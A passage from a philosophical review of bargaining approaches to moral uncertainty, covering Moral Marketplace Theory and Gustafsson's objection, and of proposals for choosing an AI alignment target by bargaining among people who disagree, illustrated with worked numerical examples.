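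Kaczmarek and colleagues combine the two approaches in Moral Marketplace Theory. They keep the shares, trades and contracts from Lloyd's report, but replace Position Maximin with the symmetric Nash solution, which gives every party equal weight. Credences affect the outcome only by setting the shares. The banker's two theories begin with 60% and 40% of the money, and neither can gain unless the other loses, so the proportional split stands even if one theory is risk-averse. If they began with nothing, the formula would split the money equally whatever her credences were. As a result of the change, the theory covers only moral views that include a measure of how much better one option is than another. Kaczmarek and colleagues adopt this restriction for simplicity, but it loses an advantage of the earlier version.

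Their paper also explains why bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness is. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every product in the Nash formula by ten, so the same deal still has the highest product. If the donor has credence 0.001 in a religion, that religion controls a thousandth of her money, however many souls would be saved if it were true.

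The paper also adds a way to avoid lotteries. Suppose that someone has credence 0.1 in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it. The lottery gives her a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative in which she takes the option with the best chance of winning the lottery, so she does not push. When two theories disagree completely, this alternative gives the same verdict as My Favourite Theory.

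The paper also addresses what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the second choice, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the first. If she treats them as one decision, the representatives trade, so she does not kill and she gives the money to reducing extinction risk. If she treats them separately, there is nothing to trade and each choice is a coin toss. Lloyd's report avoided the problem by letting contracts cover all of a person's choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest instead that Jenny should consider every plan she can decide on now, which includes all four combinations of her two choices but not a plan for the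 rest of her life. This is more realistic, but it makes the boundary between decisions depend on how far ahead a person can plan.

### Gustafsson's objection

The biggest threat to bargaining is an argument about sequences of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) considers someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read a new argument for one of them. She doesn't know which theory it will support, but she knows it will raise her credence in that theory somewhat, say to 0.6. She will then choose between a partisan option, the best one according to the theory she now favours, and a compromise.

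| The new argument favours | Option | Value on first theory | Value on second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | Partisan | 5 | 1 |
| First theory | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Second theory | Partisan | 1 | 5 |
| Second theory | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she always takes the partisan option. If the first theory is true, then by her own credences there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so her policy has an expected value of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. Always compromising would be worth 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true, so her policy is worse than always compromising according to both theories. This conclusion doesn't require comparing value between theories. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid such comparisons fail in the same way, and argues that the problem is general.

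Gustafsson does not discuss bargaining, but it is easy to test. After she has read the argument, the representatives cannot make a deal, because any move towards the compromise is better according to one theory and worse according to the other. On the version of Moral Marketplace Theory without lotteries, she takes the partisan option every time and gets 3.4. With lotteries, she takes it 60% of the time. If the first theory is true, this is worth 4.6 when the argument favours that theory and 2.2 when it does not. The average is 3.64, which is better than 3.4 but still worse than 4. Dividing a sum of money between the two options gives the same figures if value is proportional to money.

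Under Lloyd's rule about changes of credence, a contract between the representatives does not solve the problem. Before the decision-maker reads the argument, both representatives would agree always to compromise. Once she has read it, the rule requires her to act as if she had always known what it said. On that assumption, the favoured theory's representative would never have signed, so the agreement no longer holds.

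Lloyd could instead make the contract binding. Gustafsson objects to a similar proposal, arguing that a conscientious person should not ignore new moral evidence and that no earlier time is special enough to settle her plans. Lloyd gives very similar reasons for cancelling contracts. A compromise might be to let contracts bind only against changes of mind that the person expected when she made them, but she would still be setting aside evidence she now has.

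Neither Lloyd's report nor the paper by Kaczmarek and colleagues answers this argument. In their paper on agent-centred options, Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite Gustafsson's article among the sources of "several decisive objections" to My Favourite Theory. If the argument is decisive there, it is hard to see why it would be less decisive against bargaining. Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes the test as long as the exchange rate between theories stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary, and Gustafsson concludes that it might still be the best approach available. Bargaining theorists can take some comfort from Côté (2023), who argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. If that is right, we have to choose between theories by deciding which pathological results are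 easiest to accept.

### Two papers outside the bargaining approach

In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose a modified rule that leaves people some moral freedom by averaging requiring and justifying strengths separately across theories. If you are equally torn between Muñoz's theory and Singer's, the average justification for keeping your legs is 5.25. That outweighs the requirement to save five people, which is 5, but not the requirement to save eight, which is 8. Moral Marketplace Theory protects freedom differently, by letting a representative whose theory leaves a choice open use its share either way. Averaging requires comparisons between theories and brings back fanaticism, while bargaining avoids both. Kaczmarek and Lloyd defend such comparisons with examples that Lloyd's report had explained away, such as the claim that killing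 animals is a much more serious wrong if they have rights like ours. In the report, Lloyd took this claim to compare killing animals with some benchmark wrong, such as killing humans, within each theory. In the later paper, he and Kaczmarek treat it as an ordinary comparison across theories, and attribute the trouble with average utilitarianism to that theory's own absurdities. Lloyd has therefore published arguments both for and against comparisons between theories, and the choice between averaging and bargaining largely depends on whether such comparisons can be made.

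*Moral uncertainty and expected truthlikeness* uses a term from the philosophy of science. Truthlikeness is how close a claim is to the truth, even if it is false, and expected truthlikeness is its average closeness, weighted by credence in each possibility. The exact problem and proposal in Lloyd's paper are unconfirmed. But the notion bears on an old difficulty for My Favourite Theory, which can follow an outlier even when most of a person's credence lies in a cluster of similar views. A theory in the cluster could have higher expected truthlikeness than the outlier, even if it was less likely to be exactly true. Following the theory with the highest expected truthlikeness would still differ from bargaining, since it would require a measure of distance between theories and would give the banker's whole budget to one theory.

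## Choosing values for AI when people disagree

Anyone who builds an AI system to advise judges on sentencing has to choose its alignment target, the values, preferences or rules it should follow. If the target reflects the values of only part of society, the system may pursue goals that everyone else considers unjust or dangerous. *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (Lloyd 2024) proposes choosing the target by a kind of bargain. The disagreement here is between different people, many of whom may have no moral doubts, rather than between theories in one donor's mind.

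The article appeared online in November 2024 and in the 2025 volume of *Philosophical Studies*. Its subject fits the interests listed on Lloyd's CAIS profile, but it is unconfirmed whether the article came out of his fellowship there.

Only some AI systems raise this problem. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that when a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree about it lose only the gains from cooperating. Disagreement is more dangerous when the system can seriously harm others. An assistant that plans holidays can follow its user's preferences, but a sentencing system cannot follow everyone's views about punishment, because those views conflict. Lloyd's examples of the problem come from warfare, judicial sentencing, medicine and governance, where a single decision often affects many people.

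When people disagree about morality, Lloyd looks for a compromise. A developer could instead pick the moral theory it believes to be true, or treat the pattern of disagreement as evidence about which theory is true. Gabriel (2020) had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than the true ones.

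### Votes and averages

Lloyd rejects two earlier proposals. The first is a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views vote on what to do. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version for one uncertain person, who gives each theory delegates in proportion to her credence in it. For a whole society, the delegates would represent the views of the people affected. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of CAIS, discusses an automated version in which an AI simulates the delegates' negotiations and follows their vote. For example, a utilitarian delegation might want to replace humanity, and a Kantian one would resist. Hendrycks adds that a parliament does not guarantee a good result for humans.

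The second proposal is to maximise socially expected choiceworthiness. This is roughly the averaging rule for moral uncertainty, with society's spread of opinion in place of one person's credences. If each person is certain of one view, a view's weight is the share of people who hold it.

Lloyd argues that both proposals have several problems, particularly that they miss attractive compromises. In an example with invented numbers, two groups that make up 60% and 40% of the population must choose one of three policies for an AI system.

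| Policy | Value to the 60% group | Value to the 40% group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 6.5 | 5 | 5.9 |

A score of 6.5 means that the larger group finds C exactly as good as a 65% chance of its favourite policy and a 35% chance of its least favourite. C gives that group most of what it wants and the smaller group half of what it wants, while A gives the smaller group nothing. Yet a majority vote selects A, which also has the higher average score, 6 to 5.9. A Borda count, which *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* considers for a moral parliament, also selects A. If voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second, A averages 1.2 points and C averages 1.

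A defender of averaging could accept this result. If the two columns share a scale, A does slightly more good overall, and we may prefer C only because we doubt that they do. But that doubt is reasonable, and a small change in scale changes the result. C wins if we multiply the smaller group's figures by anything between 1.05 and 1.95, and B wins above 1.95. The example is therefore a stronger argument against relying on the scale than against averaging itself.

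One possible fix is variance normalisation, which rescales each view's figures so that all views have the same spread. Lloyd discusses it critically in another 2025 article, *Moral uncertainty, expected choiceworthiness, and variance normalization*, listed by PhilPeople. In the example, it raises the smaller group's figures by about 1.5%, and A still wins, 6 to 5.93.

The objection to parliaments depends on how the delegates vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which a policy with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. If both groups vote for their favourites, the larger can expect 6 and the smaller 4, so both would be better off agreeing on C. But each would then gain by breaking the agreement. If the smaller group votes for C, the larger can expect 8.6 by voting for A, compared with 6.5 by voting for C. Similarly, the smaller group can expect 7 rather than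 5 by voting for B when the larger votes for C. The delegates will therefore reach the compromise only if they can make binding deals. A parliament that allows such deals avoids Lloyd's objection, at least in this example, but is very close to a bargaining theory.

### The bargain

The details of Lloyd's own target are unconfirmed, including how it weights the parties, what disagreement point it uses and how it selects an outcome. Lloyd's work on moral uncertainty offers two rules for selecting an outcome, and both select C in the example.

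The asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no lotteries among the options, selects C from either of two disagreement points. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), A and B each leave one group with no gain, so their products are zero, while the product for C is 6.5^0.6 × 5^0.4, or about 5.85. If failing to reach a deal instead leads to a random draw, in which each group's chance of choosing the policy equals its share of the population, the disagreement point is (6, 4). A would leave the smaller group below 4 and B would leave the larger group below 6, so only C is acceptable to both. Position Maximin, the rule from Lloyd's 2022 report that uses only rankings, also selects C in both cases.

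Unlike averaging, neither rule requires the groups to share a scale. There is also some evidence that people find the Nash approach fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to judge compromises between groups with different preferences. Participants strongly preferred compromises chosen by multiplying the groups' values to those chosen by adding them. This supports Lloyd's claim about attractive compromises, though it doesn't show that the preferred compromises are in fact fair.

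Bargaining also seems better suited to disagreement between people than to one person's uncertainty. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, but they are discussing a single agent. The main argument for averaging across moral views in that case is the analogy with uncertainty about facts, and a society split 60/40 between people who are certain is not 60% confident of anything. Contracts also make more sense between people, because we normally expect people to keep their promises to one another, whereas Lloyd would not let a person's past credences bind her once she has changed her mind. A society could therefore agree in advance to keep a compromise even if opinion later shifts, which would avoid much of the problem Gustafsson raises for bargaining within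 one mind.

### Fallbacks, threats and extreme views

The two disagreement points lead to the same choice in the example only because C is a good compromise. If C were worth just 1 to each group, the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0) would still select it, although both groups would prefer the draw. The draw is therefore the better disagreement point here, because it rules out a compromise that both groups consider worse than the draw.

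But the draw lets a view gain influence when its favourite policy is terrible for everyone else, even though higher stakes give it no extra weight under the Nash solution. Suppose that B, the smaller group's favourite policy, is worth −100 to the larger group instead of 0, and that a fourth policy, D, is worth 1 to the larger group and 8 to the smaller. The larger group's expected value from the draw falls from 6 to (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −100) = −34, so it would now accept D, which it would previously have refused. The Nash product is about 14.7 for D and 9.2 for C, so the bargain moves from C to D. The larger group's score falls from 6.5 to 1 only because B has become more harmful to it.

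If groups can choose what they would do without a deal, they have a reason to make threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor explores ways to set the fallback that would give threats less influence, but treats the problem as open. Another option is to use whatever would happen without the AI system as the fallback. For sentencing, this would mean human judges carrying on as before. Nobody can worsen that fallback just by holding an extreme view, but it favors people who already like how judges sentence.

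The parties may also disagree about which bargaining rule is fair, as *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* points out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares several rules for dividing a pie between two parties, one of which values a share x at x, while the other, which is more risk-averse, values it at √x. The Nash solution gives the risk-averse party a third of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalises the parties' gains as fractions of the most each could get, gives it about 38%. Of these two rules, the risk-averse party therefore has reason to prefer the second, and the other party the first. If they bargained over which rule to use, they would need a rule for that bargain too.

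### Parties and preferences

Animals and future people cannot bargain. If the parties to the bargain are the moral views of living people, animals count only to the extent that those people care about them. If 10% of the population thinks that animal suffering matters greatly, the animals' advocates have a tenth of the weight, whether the system affects a thousand animals or a billion. This fits poorly with the view in Lloyd's article on moral status that all or almost all animals have the same status.

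Giving future people seats of their own goes too far the other way. If there will be 100 trillion of them, as Greaves and colleagues assume, and everyone has equal weight, people alive today would together have less than 0.01% of the total. Even if each future person counted for 1/500 as much as a present one, as with the floor in Lloyd's malaria argument, future people would still have about 96% of the weight. Representing them through the views of the living therefore seems more workable, though it leaves them dependent on our goodwill.

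The Nash solution also requires information that is hard to collect about how much worse each person considers one policy than another. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* scores each respondent on a set of dilemmas by the percentage of her choices that clearly fit a given ethical theory. These scores could help to set the weights in a parliament, but they would not provide the information that the Nash solution needs. Position Maximin, which is part of Lloyd's earlier theory, needs only rankings. These are easier to collect, so it may be more useful here than it was for a single donor.

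People may also misreport their preferences. Suppose the draw is the fallback and there is another compromise, worth 6.2 to the larger group and 5.5 to the smaller. If everyone is honest, the Nash solution selects C. But if the smaller group falsely claims that C is worth less than 4 to it, C is no longer acceptable and the second compromise is selected, which gives the smaller group half a point more than C would have.

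An AI system could simulate the negotiation instead of asking people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to list everyone involved, think of possible solutions and work out what ideal bargainers would agree to. The model then treats the result as the moral answer. This takes few resources and gives people no chance to misreport their preferences, but it relies on the model's picture of what each group wants. If that picture comes mostly from one part of society, the compromise will mostly reflect that part's views, which is the danger Lloyd set out to avoid.

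### Legitimacy, safety and adoption

Even a well-designed bargain may not give people good reason to accept its results. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing moral judgments, training on human feedback, and training a model to follow a written constitution. They argue that none of these existing approaches gives people good reason to accept an AI system's morally controversial outputs, either as evidence of what is right or as the result of a politically legitimate process.

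A bargain does not meet the demand for evidence, since it takes people's values as they are. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. If such arguments succeed, even a fair compromise may only combine mistaken values. Bargaining does better on political legitimacy, because each group can see that it got more than it would have without a deal. But that supports the deal only if what each group would have had without it was fair, and people are not bound by a deal that a computer predicts they would have made. A real negotiation between representatives whom people had authorised would have a much stronger claim on them, though it would be slower.

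It is also unconfirmed whether anyone has published a direct reply to Lloyd, but some recent work challenges the search for a single alignment target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites an argument that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders, and describes approaches that let different stakeholders set their own targets. If the argument is sound, it presumably applies to targets reached by bargaining too. Separate targets could let two users have assistants with different values, but they are of little help where one decision affects everybody, such as the sentence a defendant receives.

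A widely acceptable target might still be unsafe. In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Lloyd cites, William D'Alessandro argues that an AI system can follow good moral rules and still be unsafe, or be safe without following them. He argues that safety should come first when the two conflict. A developer who agreed could set safety limits first and let the parties bargain only over policies within them. Groups that objected to the limits would then have less influence than their size would otherwise give them.

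Lloyd's earlier publication on AI, written with D'Alessandro and Nathaniel Sharadin, was about misuse. *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2023) warned that assistants such as ChatGPT made it easier for malicious people to produce biological and chemical weapons, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. It added that AI-assisted misinformation could make an attack more harmful. The three philosophers proposed, among other policies, that subject-matter experts evaluate biomedical AI systems before release. Their assessment of the danger concerned 2023 systems, but the case for testing before release applies regardless of whose values a system follows.

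AI companies have little incentive to adopt Lloyd's target, because they already choose their systems' values. A company that refuses to bargain keeps full control, and any deal would probably give it less. *Governing AI through character* describes how the AI company Anthropic's judgments enter its model Claude through the choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. *Bargaining Over Bias* notes that designers almost always set fairness parameters alone, and tests alternatives in a simulation with 20 stakeholders. A procedure that combines the median with the Nash solution raised the simulated stakeholders' total satisfaction by about 60%, but total satisfaction is close to the standard that Lloyd rejects.

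The better argument for adoption is that developers have to combine people's values somehow. Halpern (2026) explains in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training on human feedback already turns many people's judgments into one objective, and that even with a written constitution, someone must settle conflicts between its principles. Making the rule for combining values explicit would at least let outsiders criticise it. A court service buying a sentencing system seems a more likely first user than an AI company, because courts already have to justify their decisions to people who disagree about punishment.
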